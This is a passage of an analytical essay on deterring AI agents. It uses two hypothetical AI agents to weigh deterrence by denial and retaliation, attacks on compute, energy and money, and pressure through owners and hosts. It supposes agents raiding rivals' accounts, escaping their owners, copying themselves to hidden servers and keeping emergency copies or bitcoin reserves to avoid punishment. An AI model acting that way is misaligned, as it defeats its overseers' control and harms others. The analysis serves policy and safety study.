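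Whether a system weighs possible losses doesn't depend on how many copies of it exist. Schelling compared the power to hurt to forcing a car through an intersection, which works only if the other driver values his car or his limbs. The threat, he added, "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". He was writing in 1966, when an unmanned vehicle could not consider the damage at all. An AI agent that compares the prices of freight contracts can presumably also compare the gain from a raid with the likely loss, though it might do so badly or not value what its opponent threatens.

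That last possibility may be the most serious for a system that has escaped its owner. Birch can guess what Alder values from the contracts Alder bids for. An opponent of a runaway system would have to infer the system's goals from its behaviour, and if it guessed wrong, it could threaten something the system does not value.

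## Can defence take the place of retaliation when the attacker can always try again?

Birch can threaten Alder only if it knows what Alder values, but it can guard its own accounts without knowing this. If its defences make a raid not worth attempting, Alder stays away and Birch never has to retaliate. Snyder called this deterrence by denial. But Alder survives every failed raid and can try again the next day.

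### The price of an attempt

Suppose Birch keeps $100,000 in an account and does not retaliate against break-ins. An attempt costs Alder $1,000 and succeeds 2% of the time. It brings in $2,000 on average, so Alder comes out $1,000 ahead each time it tries. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*1 − 0.98ⁿ*

If a defence stops 98% of attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is 18% after 10 attempts, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100. Alder needs 50 attempts on average, so it spends about $50,000 to win $100,000, and the defence does not deter it.

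If an attempt costs $3,000 instead, Alder loses $1,000 on average each time, and the whole campaign costs about $150,000. Alder then has no reason to start, even though it has not been destroyed or weakened. In terms of the basic condition, denial works without retaliation when *qB < k*. Birch can achieve this by raising the cost of an attempt above $2,000, cutting the chance of success below 1%, or keeping less than $50,000 in any one account.

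Alder's past failures do not affect this condition, so after 100 failed attempts at $1,000 each, the next one is worth as much as the first. But if each failure carried a 10% chance of destroying Alder for good, its chance of ever getting in would be only 17%.

Armies have often relied on wearing the attacker down. Harknett (2023), in *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments*, gives the example of Verdun, where attrition eventually ended the offensives. In computer networks, he argues, a defender can stop the current attack, but this barely reduces the attacker's capacity for the next one. An indestructible attacker could still run out of money. With only $20,000 to spend at $1,000 an attempt, Alder would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. But Alder earns money from its freight contracts, so Birch can't count on it running out.

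Denial between AI systems therefore depends on what an attempt costs, and automation may make attempts very cheap. If Alder could try for $1, Birch would have to keep the chance of success below one in 100,000.

Birch can push the cost back up by imposing a small punishment for failed attempts. If it traces one attempt in five and each time persuades a host to close an account worth $10,000 to Alder, that adds $2,000 to the average cost of an attempt.

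### Learning and patching

So far we have assumed that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, Alder may learn from each failure, and Birch may fix any weakness it reveals.

| Case | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | What Alder does | Chance it ever succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $1,000 | 2% every time | Keeps trying | Approaches 100% |
| Attempts cost more | $3,000 | 2% every time | Never starts | 0% |
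| Alder learns | $3,000 | 2%, rising 0.2 points after each failure | Keeps trying | Approaches 100% |
| Birch patches | $1,000 | 2%, falling by a tenth after each failure | Stops after 7 attempts | 10% |

When Alder learns, each of its first five attempts loses money if counted separately. But the campaign succeeds after about 21 attempts on average, at a cost of about $62,000, so an attacker that looks ahead will accept the early losses. A price that deters a single attempt may therefore be too low to deter a series.

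Patching limits how much an attacker gains by trying again. Even if Alder kept trying forever, its chance of ever succeeding would be only about 18%. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* makes a similar point about cyberattacks on data centres, where an attacker that uses a previously unknown software flaw exposes it and loses it to a future patch.

But Birch can patch only what it notices, and only between attempts. If Alder's copies made 35 attempts at once, Birch would have no time to patch anything, and the chance of success would be 51% again. At $1,000 per attempt, the attack would still be worthwhile for Alder. At $3,000, Alder would pay $105,000 for about an even chance at $100,000. Unlike patching, a high cost per attempt therefore works against simultaneous attacks too.

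### Cyber persistence theory

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that deterrence is the wrong model for most conflict in computer networks. Their cyber persistence theory starts from the fact that these networks are connected, which leaves rivals permanently within each other's reach. Harknett called this "constant contact" in a C4ISRNET interview, *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017).

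According to Harknett, nuclear deterrence worked because nobody could dispute how much damage would follow an attack. A cyber attacker can hope to avoid that damage. Most cyber operations also involve no threat. The attacker takes something limited and keeps it because the victim does not notice, or cannot or will not respond. Alder would be doing this if it quietly read Birch's bids for a month.

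Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, write that deterrence has failed against attacks below the level of armed conflict, though it may succeed against cyberattacks as damaging as an armed attack. The effects of the smaller attacks can still accumulate. They mention North Korea, which has used money from cyber campaigns to pay for missile and nuclear programmes.

*Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2021) argues that better defence is necessary but not enough on its own. It recommends that a state keep looking for weaknesses in its own systems and its rivals', and act on them first, instead of waiting to retaliate. US Cyber Command adopted this approach in 2018 under the name persistent engagement. For example, it sent teams to Montenegro to improve American defences before the 2020 election.

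The theory seems right that a defender can't wear down an attacker that loses nothing when it fails, but that doesn't make denial hopeless. Fischerkeller and colleagues reject "attritional denial", which depends on using up the attacker's strength, whereas the $3,000 cost of an attempt deterred Alder while its strength was intact. The theory fits best where attempts are so cheap that no affordable defence can make them unprofitable, which may describe much of today's cyber conflict.

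Its critics focus on what constant operations achieve. The theorists expect rivals to learn each other's limits by testing them, which should make the contest more predictable. According to Chatham House, advocates of the American policy also assume that states get used to frequent cyber incidents and feel less need to escalate.

Jason Healey and the political scientist Jack Snyder doubt this. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), they find no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years of the policy. They add that each side tends to see its own moves as acceptable and the other's as violations. For instance, American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he believed the Panama Papers leak was an American operation.

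The lack of a visible decline is weak evidence against the policy by itself, because attacks might have grown even faster without it. Healey and Snyder's point about costs may matter more. They write that rivalry can settle down when a dollar of defence more than offsets a dollar of attack, and they expect nothing like that in cyberspace soon. If they are right, Birch would struggle to make raids unprofitable at a price it could afford.

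There is also some evidence that threats work below the level of war. Healey and Snyder point out that one of the steepest falls in hostile activity followed the political pressure the United States began putting on China in 2013 over the theft of companies' secrets. In 2025, RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* still recommended deterrence through faster, proportionate responses to small intrusions. For larger attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja observe that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke retaliation.

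### What happened after takedowns

Police and technology companies have repeatedly attacked criminal networks that they could not eliminate. The Federal Bureau of Investigation dismantled Cyclops Blink, a Russian network of hijacked devices, in March 2022, before Russia had used it against American interests. Fischerkeller and colleagues count this as a success for acting early. In three other cases, the targeted group kept its staff, its software or spare servers.

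| Group | Business | Takedown | Time to return | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | Renting out access to hijacked computers | January 2021 | About 10 months | About 130,000 computers by March 2022, compared with 1.6 million before |
| LockBit | Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays | February 2024 | 5 days | 69 active partners by May 2024, compared with 194 before |
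| Lumma | Software that steals passwords | May 2025 | Weeks | Near its earlier level by July 2025 |

The figures come from different organisations and measure different things. The US Justice Department counted Emotet's computers before the takedown, and the network company Lumen counted them afterwards. Britain's National Crime Agency counted the criminals who carried out attacks with LockBit's software, and the security company Trend Micro tracked the accounts that Lumma targeted.

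All three groups came back, but the damage lasted longer when the takedown removed something hard to replace. Police used Emotet's own network to send out a program that uninstalled it from the computers it had hijacked, so it had to start again with machines that another criminal network controlled. LockBit had backup servers and was online again within a week, but most of its partners left after police took over its website and showed them that they could be identified. The Lumma takedown seized about 2,300 web addresses, which are cheap to replace.

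Alder is probably most like LockBit. It could restore its copies within days, but it depends on hosts and trading partners who might not return. These cases also suggest that a raid on Birch's servers would gain Alder little lasting advantage unless it destroyed something Birch could not quickly replace.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The sabotage scheme that Hendrycks and Khoja defend also relies on attacks that may have to be repeated. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI system strong enough to dominate it, so any state that tried should expect others to sabotage its project.

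The attacks they describe escalate from espionage to covert interference with a model's training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and then to missile strikes on the same targets. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI.

Most of the ladder is denial, because sabotage is meant to make the project fail. The threat to other assets is punishment, because losing them would leave the state worse off even if the project succeeded. The difference matters because of an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. The objection is that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

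A state in this position is like Alder trying to get into Birch's account, because each attempt to train the system could win it a very large prize. If sabotage ruined 98% of attempts, the state would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35. The cost might stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a project's data centres to protect it would bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and add years to construction. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue, in reply to their critics, that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked, which would leave less for research.

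The most detailed criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. In it, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly, though he admits that this is a limited sample.

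If denial only causes delay, he continues, the threat has to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate. The trigger is also unclear. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research, but Abecassis thinks this could proceed too fast for a rival to detect it and respond. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, worries about false alarms, such as an attack on a state that bought chips for ordinary cloud computing.

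In another MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that the number of usable sabotage methods might fall to zero as each side uses them up and strengthens its defences. The saboteur's chances would then shrink, like the attacker's in the patching case. So would Birch's if it relied on cyberattacks to retaliate against Alder. Patching protects both sides from raids, but it also weakens the threat of retaliation.

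Sabotage may itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer risking American dominance to risking a nuclear response. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts the chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI development by at least six months at about 25%. He multiplies his estimates that China would expect a rival's superintelligence to disempower it (70%), that it would then attack (60%), and that the United States would back down (60%).

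MIRI's own proposal relies much more on inspection. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented in 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train models and tracks the chips. Both sides could check compliance. Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions first, but could go on to sabotage the violator's project.

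Even if MAIM works, it mainly protects against systems that do not exist yet. Training a leading model takes large data centres that a rival can find and damage. Once Alder is trained and its copies are running in three countries, destroying the data centre that produced it would at most delay the next version.

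## Can compute, energy and money be held at risk instead?

Alder, an AI system with copies in three countries, still needs servers, electricity and money every day. An opponent holds one of these resources at risk if it can take that resource away whenever it chooses. Alder can replace most of what it uses, so the damage an opponent can threaten depends largely on how long replacement takes.

### Sizing the loss

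Suppose Alder does 100 units of work a day. Birch retaliates for a raid by removing 60% of Alder's capacity, which then returns evenly over 50 days. Alder loses 60 units a day at first, 30 a day halfway through, and nothing by the end. The total loss is

*L = ½ × 60 × 50 = 1,500 units*

or 15 days' output. Halving the recovery time helps Alder exactly as much as halving the damage.

Suppose the raid would bring Alder a net gain of 500 units, and Alder expects Birch to retaliate half the time. The basic condition for deterrence is then met only if *L* is above 1,000 units.

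| Case | Loss from retaliation | Days of output | Expected loss | Does Alder attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity returns over 50 days | 1,500 | 15 | 750 | No |
| Capacity returns over 5 days | 150 | 1.5 | 75 | Yes |
| Capacity returns over 200 days | 6,000 | 60 | 3,000 | No |
| 50 days, with spare servers worth 30 units a day | 375 | 3.75 | 188 | Yes |
| 50 days, but Alder is impatient | 750 | 7.5 | 375 | Yes |

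The spare servers sit idle somewhere Birch does not hit, and Alder switches them on immediately. They cover half the shortfall on the first day and all of it after 25 days, so they remove three quarters of the loss. Alder has to pay for hardware it rarely uses, but it becomes freer to attack, so Birch might reasonably worry if Alder started buying them.

The impatient Alder has a discount factor of 0.95 per day, so it values each day's output at 95% of the previous day's. Losses several weeks away hardly matter to it, while it gets the prize immediately.

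Patience can also make an attack more attractive, because a temporary loss may not deter a patient agent from taking something it can keep. Suppose the raid would bring in 5 extra units a day forever and Birch is certain to retaliate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra income is worth about 500 units today and the loss about 1,280, so Alder leaves Birch alone. With a discount factor of 0.999, the income is worth 5,000 units and the loss just under 1,500, so Alder gains by attacking.

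### Compute

An AI system needs compute, or computing power, more than any other resource. States can bomb the data centres that house it, hackers can disable the machines, and hosts can stop renting them out. Brookings describes data centres as "costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable".

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. At the end of April, Amazon expected the Emirati repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was still effectively offline and that AWS could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. But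 by then most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

Amazon lost the use of buildings for more than six months, but its customers could move their software elsewhere. If Alder had 60% of its capacity in those buildings and replaced none of it for 180 days, it would lose 108 days' output. If it rented replacements over a week, it would lose about two days' output. Alder is a tenant, so destroying a data centre may harm its host much more than it harms Alder.

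Replacement servers might be scarce, though. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas's publication that people do not realise how little computing capacity is available. If an attack displaced thousands of tenants at once, Alder would have to compete with them for servers. Insurance could cover the higher rent, but it would not help if no servers were available. An insurer might also refuse to cover an agent known for provoking its rivals.

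Even states might struggle to keep a rival's compute down for long. A published model of strikes on American and Chinese AI infrastructure removes some of each country's forecast computing power and calculates how long this would delay training a system of a given ability. In the model, destroying 50 to 90% of existing compute caused little delay, because both countries add more compute each year than they did the year before.

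Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and expects to have 200 after one year and 800 after three. An attack destroys 90 units but leaves construction plans unchanged. After a year the country has 110 units, which is 45% less than planned. After three years it has 710, which is only 11% less.

In the model, attacking the few factories that make and package advanced chips caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long. This works best before the rival has installed most of the chips it needs, but at that stage there is also less evidence that its AI is dangerous enough to justify an attack. Destroying new data centres as they opened was even more effective, but the attacker would have to keep bombing.

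The defending government can also reallocate the country's surviving compute. Giving nine tenths of it to the leading AI company would nearly cancel the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip factories. After lighter attacks, the company could end up with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

The modelled attacks delayed superintelligence by at most three years when launched in the final year before it was due. They would require hitting several dozen targets, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power. The results depend on uncertain forecasts of how fast AI will speed up its own development. They also assume that the defender keeps building, though private investors might well refuse to finance data centres that an enemy had just shown it could destroy.

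*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a simulation. It argues that deterrence can slow AI development but probably not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on any particular data centre.

These findings concern future systems, but Alder needs compute today. Losing 90% of its servers would immediately stop most of its bids. An attack can therefore punish a running AI system severely even if it is a poor way to prevent one from being built. The severity depends on how quickly Alder can find other servers.

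### Energy

An opponent can stop a data centre without damaging its chips by cutting off its electricity. The largest sites use so much power that they are easy to find. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* estimates 751 megawatts for a site in Indiana that Amazon operates with Anthropic, and 295 megawatts for OpenAI and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. The Indiana figure is roughly three quarters of a large nuclear reactor's output.

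Restoring power usually takes less time than repairing a bombed building. If Birch cut off 60% of Alder's capacity for two days, Alder would lose 1.2 days' output. Backup generators would reduce that loss. Destroying large transformers would do more harm, since replacements can take over a year to arrive, though Alder could again move to another site.

Making electricity more expensive is a weaker threat than interrupting it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that doubling the price would cost an American data centre less than a one-year delay would. Most of the cost of building a data centre is computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere.

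A rival could also block new construction. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that a state could use propaganda to stir up local opposition to data centres and to the electricity and water projects that serve them. This would be slow and would leave existing sites running. It would also be hard to use as a threat, because a propaganda campaign works best when nobody knows who is behind it, but deterrence requires Alder to know what Birch will do and why.

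### Money

Birch can empty Alder's accounts if it can break into them. Otherwise it needs help from a bank, a court or a company that issues digital money. How well that works depends on the kind of money.

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames North Korea. Some of the money was in tokens worth a dollar each, whose issuers can block any account that holds them. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that one issuer, Tether, froze $971 million within 37 minutes of the main theft, and another, Circle, froze $823 million three minutes later. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could do this.

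TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) puts the total frozen at about $2.7 billion and the amount the attacker still held at roughly $2.4 billion. By 12 November, the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, according to ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026).

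An earlier theft, in which hackers took around $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, went much worse for the victim. Bybit had recovered about $48 million and other firms had frozen about $30 million, together roughly 5% of the loss, according to a company statement carried by AAP in August 2026. For Binance, the frozen share was more than 40%. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that investigators can freeze stolen cryptocurrency only at certain stages, such as when the thieves exchange it for bitcoin. The thieves also made thousands of transfers to overwhelm the people tracing them.

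Freezing stolen money is closer to denial than to punishment, because the thieves lose only what they took, but it still helps. In the first example of a raid on Birch, freezing 43% of the prize would cut Alder's expected gain from $5 million to about $2.4 million. With a 50% chance of retaliation, Birch could then deter the raid by threatening a loss of about $5 million instead of $10 million.

Seizures have not deterred North Korea, however. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) attributes $12.8 billion in thefts since 2017 to the country, including $7.4 billion in 2026. The Binance theft was highly profitable even after the freezes.

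Sanctions go further than seizures, because they can deprive an attacker of money and trade that it already had. The political scientist Joseph Nye discussed several examples in 2017, including a dispute between the United States and China over commercial hacking. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese officers with stealing companies' secrets over computer networks, and China responded by boycotting a joint committee. In the summer of 2015, American officials signalled that sanctions might follow. That September, Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support such theft for commercial advantage. Sceptics doubted that all the theft had stopped, but the threat of sanctions seems to have changed at least China's official position, and the United States did not have to impose them.

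The same threat would mean less to North Korea, which has much less trade to lose than China had. Sanctions that go too far can also provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. Before Pearl Harbor, an American embargo led Japanese leaders to fear that their country would be strangled if they did nothing. If Birch took so much of Alder's money that Alder expected to go bankrupt anyway, Alder would have little reason to hold back.

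Reserves make moderate losses easier to bear. On the day the FBI announced its seizure, two weeks after the theft, Binance said it had replaced all the stolen assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. If Alder had similar savings, losing some of them would cost it money without interrupting its work. It could also keep its savings in bitcoin, which no issuer can block. But if its hosts wanted dollars, it would have to exchange the bitcoin first, and an exchange might freeze the bitcoin.

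Birch also cannot be sure that anyone would freeze Alder's money on its behalf. An issuer would probably be slower to act on one freight company's complaint about another than on the Binance theft, which was enormous and undisputed.

### Punishing or disarming?

Alder earns money with the same servers it would use to retaliate, so they are both a countervalue and a counterforce target. In the Cold War, an enemy could in principle threaten cities without threatening missiles, but Birch cannot threaten most of Alder's compute without also threatening to disarm it.

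Suppose Alder needs 50 units of daily capacity to retaliate effectively. If Birch removes 60 of Alder's 100 units, Alder needs about eight days to get back to 50. Birch may intend only to deprive Alder of 15 days' output, but Alder sees that Birch could attack it for about a week without facing effective retaliation. If Alder discovers that Birch has gained access to its servers, it cannot tell whether Birch is preparing to answer a raid or to start one, so it might strike first.

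A smaller threat could avoid this. Birch has to be able to remove more than 40% of Alder's capacity to deter the raid worth 500 units, but it must remove no more than 50% if Alder is to remain able to retaliate. A threat to remove 45% meets both conditions, but Alder would have to believe that Birch would stop there. No threat would meet both conditions if Alder needed more than 60 units to retaliate.

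Threatening money is safer, since freezing an account hurts Alder without immediately stopping its servers. Alder could also protect a group of servers for retaliation and leave the rest exposed, as a country might harden its missile silos but leave its cities undefended. Birch would have trouble verifying which servers were reserved for retaliation, because a server used to price freight can be switched to breaking into accounts the same day.

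States would face the same ambiguity. *AI Sovereignty* compares data centres that support armed forces with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists, but it also predicts attacks meant to damage a rival's economy or a particular industry. A state that learns its data centres are targets cannot know which kind of attack to expect. The attacker could also be mistaken. *Against racing to AGI* describes a scenario in which a state wrongly believes its opponent is training an advanced system in a certain data centre, fires missiles at the site, and risks a nuclear war.

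### The cost of being hard to hurt

Alder could try to escape these threats by moving out of data centres and running on thousands of cheap household devices. Suppose this reduced its output from 100 units a day to 5. If an attack then removed 60% of its capacity for the same recovery period, Alder would lose 75 units of output instead of 1,500.

But Alder would give up 95 units every day for this protection, and after 16 days it would have lost more than it would from the original attack. Unless Birch attacked more than once every 16 days, Alder would do better to stay in its data centres and accept the occasional loss.

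An agent running on cheap devices would have little to fear from Birch. It would be less dangerous to Birch but still a nuisance, because a poor agent has more reason than a rich one to risk a raid when the prize is large compared with everything it owns. If Birch punished Alder so heavily that Alder had only the cheap devices left, Birch might end up with a weaker rival that it could no longer deter.

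Alder could work from large data centres and keep a small emergency copy elsewhere, which would protect its existence but leave its income exposed. It could also look for hosts with better-protected buildings. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates began considering underground data centres after the Iranian strikes. These would be expensive, but they would not force Alder to run on weaker machines.

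Technical progress may make spreading hardware out less of a disadvantage. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that improvements in algorithms, chips and distributed computing will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing AI. If scattered hardware became nearly as productive as concentrated hardware, Alder could be both powerful and hard to hurt, and threats against its compute would deter it much less.

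### When an attack hurts the attacker too

Rivals may also hold back because they depend on the same things, a situation Nye called entanglement. A successful attack can then seriously harm the attacker too, even if the victim never retaliates or learns who did it.

He gave an example from 2009, when the Chinese army wanted the government to sell some of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that this would also be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank.

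Alder and Birch might rent servers from the same cloud company, draw power from the same grid and sell in the same market. Let *E* be what a successful attack costs the attacker through these connections. The condition for deterrence becomes

*q(B − E) − k < pL*

In the earlier example, a 50% chance of losing $8 million, an expected loss of $4 million, was too little to deter Alder from a raid with an expected gain of $5 million. If a successful raid also did $2 million of damage to Alder's own operations, the expected gain would fall to $3.8 million, and the same expected loss would be enough to deter it.

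Entanglement can also weaken retaliation. Birch might hesitate to hit a data centre that runs its own copies. If this reduced the chance of retaliation from 50% to 40%, Alder's expected loss would fall to $3.2 million and the raid would be profitable again. Shared infrastructure therefore makes peace more likely only if it discourages the first attack more than it discourages retaliation.

Entanglement should also discourage the most destructive attacks but have little effect on small raids. Wrecking a shared power grid would hurt both agents, while stealing Birch's bids would hurt only Birch. Nye similarly thought that a precise attack on a minor economic target might do little damage to the attacker.

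Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres also harmed bystanders. They disrupted the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat, and payment and trading apps, according to EnterpriseAM, a news publisher whose own website went down. The prospect of this harm did not stop Iran, which presumably had little business of its own on those servers. Harm to bystanders restrains an attacker only if the attacker cares about them or expects them to respond.

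Dependence on the same supplies can also change over time. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI examined how a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz might affect AI chip production and data centre construction. A shortage caused by such a closure could hurt both Alder and Birch, but an agent that had stockpiled chips would suffer less. An agent planning an attack would have the same reason to stockpile. If Alder suddenly moved all its copies out of the cloud it shared with Birch, Birch would have good reason to check its defences.

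## Can an AI system be deterred through the people or organisation behind it?

Alder can restore a wiped server within days, but no backup can replace the staff, creditors or reputation of the shipping group that owns Alder. Birch could try to deter Alder through the people and organisations behind it in three ways. It could threaten the group, so that the group restrains Alder. It could rely on Alder caring what happens to the group. Or it could get Alder's hosts to withdraw the servers, accounts or legal standing that Alder uses.

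### A principal that has to restrain its agent

A threat against the shipping group works only if the group hears of it, can restrain Alder, and would lose more from the penalty than from restraining it. Suppose Alder has a 20% chance of raiding Birch in any year without supervision. Supervision costs $1 million a year and cuts the chance to 5%. If half of all raids lead to a penalty, and the group gains nothing from a raid, supervision pays for itself once the penalty exceeds about $13 million. If supervision cuts the chance only to 18%, the penalty has to exceed $100 million.

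A group that cannot supervise Alder can still stop using it. If Alder earns $4 million a year apart from any raids, the group is better off retiring it once the penalty exceeds $40 million. A heavy penalty can therefore influence even a group with hardly any control over Alder, provided Alder stops when the group retires it. If Alder has copied itself to servers the group doesn't know about, the penalty hurts the group without restraining Alder. It may also give the group a reason to hide the escape.

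### States and the armed groups they shelter

Governments have often tried to stop an armed group by threatening the state that pays or shelters it. The results vary widely.

| State | Armed group | Pressure on the state | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | PKK, a Kurdish group fighting Turkey | Turkey massed troops and threatened war in 1998 | Syria expelled the group's leader within weeks |
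| Jordan | Palestinian fighters | Israeli raids in the late 1960s | The army drove the fighters out in 1970–71 |
| Lebanon | Palestinian fighters | Israeli commandos destroyed about a dozen airliners in Beirut in 1968 | The government agreed in 1969 to let the fighters operate |
| Libya | Several foreign groups, including the IRA | American air strikes in 1986, UN sanctions from 1992 | Libya gave up such groups around the end of the 1990s |
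| Afghanistan | al-Qaeda | UN sanctions from 1999, American threats | The Taliban kept sheltering Osama bin Laden and lost power in 2001 |

Syria knew where the PKK's leader was, had a weaker army than Turkey, and could do without him. Turkey could also check whether Syria had done what it asked. Lebanon's government was too weak and divided to control the fighters on its territory, so Israel achieved little by destroying Lebanese airliners. Jordan's army was strong enough to control the fighters there. But King Hussein acted largely because they were threatening his own rule, and only partly because of Israeli pressure.

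Libya did not change course after the air strikes. Two years later, a bomb that a Scottish court attributed to a Libyan intelligence officer killed 270 people at Lockerbie. After years of sanctions, Libya handed over two suspects in 1999 and agreed in 2003 to pay up to $2.7 billion in compensation. Losing power is about the worst punishment a government can suffer, but it did not change the Taliban's behaviour for good. They returned to power in 2021, and al-Qaeda's next leader was living in Kabul when an American drone killed him in 2022.

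A sponsor can also be too dangerous to punish. After gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, India did not attack Pakistan, which denied any official role and had nuclear weapons.

Five well-known cases cannot give a success rate, but they suggest that pressure works best on a state that can control the armed group and does not need it much. If the shipping group can find and stop every copy of Alder, it has the kind of control Syria had; otherwise it is closer to Lebanon. It probably needs Alder more than Syria needed the PKK, because Alder earns the shipping group's income.

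Courts have set a high standard for holding a sponsor responsible. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. But the court did not hold the United States responsible for the Contras' abuses, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. A similar rule for AI agents would give a principal a reason to supervise its agent less. The shipping group could give Alder money and a broad goal, avoid asking how Alder pursued it, and then disown the raid.

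### An agent that cares about its principal

Alder might hold back to protect the group even if nobody there were watching. Its developer may have trained it to protect its owner, or its goal may require a solvent owner, since Alder cannot win contracts for a company that no longer exists. Like any threat, a threat to the group deters Alder only if Alder believes that holding back would keep the group safe.

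In the earlier example, a 50% chance of losing $8 million was too little to deter Alder from a raid with an expected gain of $5 million. Suppose retaliation would also cost the group $10 million, which Alder had not counted. Alder would then hold back if it gave the group's loss more than a fifth of the weight it gives its own losses.

Even if Alder cares about the group, it might not hold back. It might conclude that the group would be better off with the contracts despite the penalty, or it might attack first to protect the group. If Alder cares only about contracts, a threat to the staff gives it no reason to stop unless it would lose business without them. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models respond to threats against staff.

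The closest human evidence comes from the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s, when Israel demolished the family homes of suicide bombers, who could not be punished themselves. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found in 2015 that these demolitions led to an immediate fall in suicide attacks, while demolitions based on a house's location rather than its owner's actions led to an increase. An Israeli military committee had reached a less favourable view of the punitive demolitions in 2005, and the army suspended them for several years. If the 2015 findings are right, people respond to threats against those they care about, but only when their own restraint would keep those people safe.

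An agent that responds to such threats is also easier to extort. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion among the forms of conflict between AI agents. If Birch could make Alder surrender a contract by threatening the group's staff, the group might prefer an agent that ignored such threats. That would protect the staff from extortion, but it would also remove a reason for Alder not to raid.

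### Hosts that withdraw their services

Birch might complain to Alder's data centres, banks and payment companies instead. These companies must be able to tell which accounts are Alder's, and they need a reason to act, such as a court order or fear for their reputation. The threat is serious only if Alder cannot easily find other hosts.

In late 2010, after WikiLeaks began releasing leaked American diplomatic cables, Amazon stopped hosting its site, and PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling its donations. Supporters soon put more than a thousand copies of the site online, which made its documents almost impossible to remove. But the copies did much less to protect the organisation's ability to work. In October 2011 it suspended publication to raise money, saying that the payment blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue.

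Alder depends on its hosts in the same way, though it could prepare for being cut off by opening accounts under other names or using hosts that ignore complaints, as many criminals do. Hosts could also act on false complaints, and if Birch could get Alder cut off without evidence, Alder would gain little safety by behaving well. A host that would restore service after compensation keeps more influence over Alder than one that bans it permanently.

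If the shipping group goes bankrupt and Alder keeps running with no one in charge of it, Birch has no principal to threaten. Alder may no longer care about anybody Birch can reach, but it still needs servers and a way to pay for them. The threat of losing its hosts may be the only one of these threats that still works, and even that would fail if Alder ran on stolen computing power. Agents that no longer have owners are therefore harder to deter than agents with many copies and a solvent owner.

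### Hostages as security for a promise

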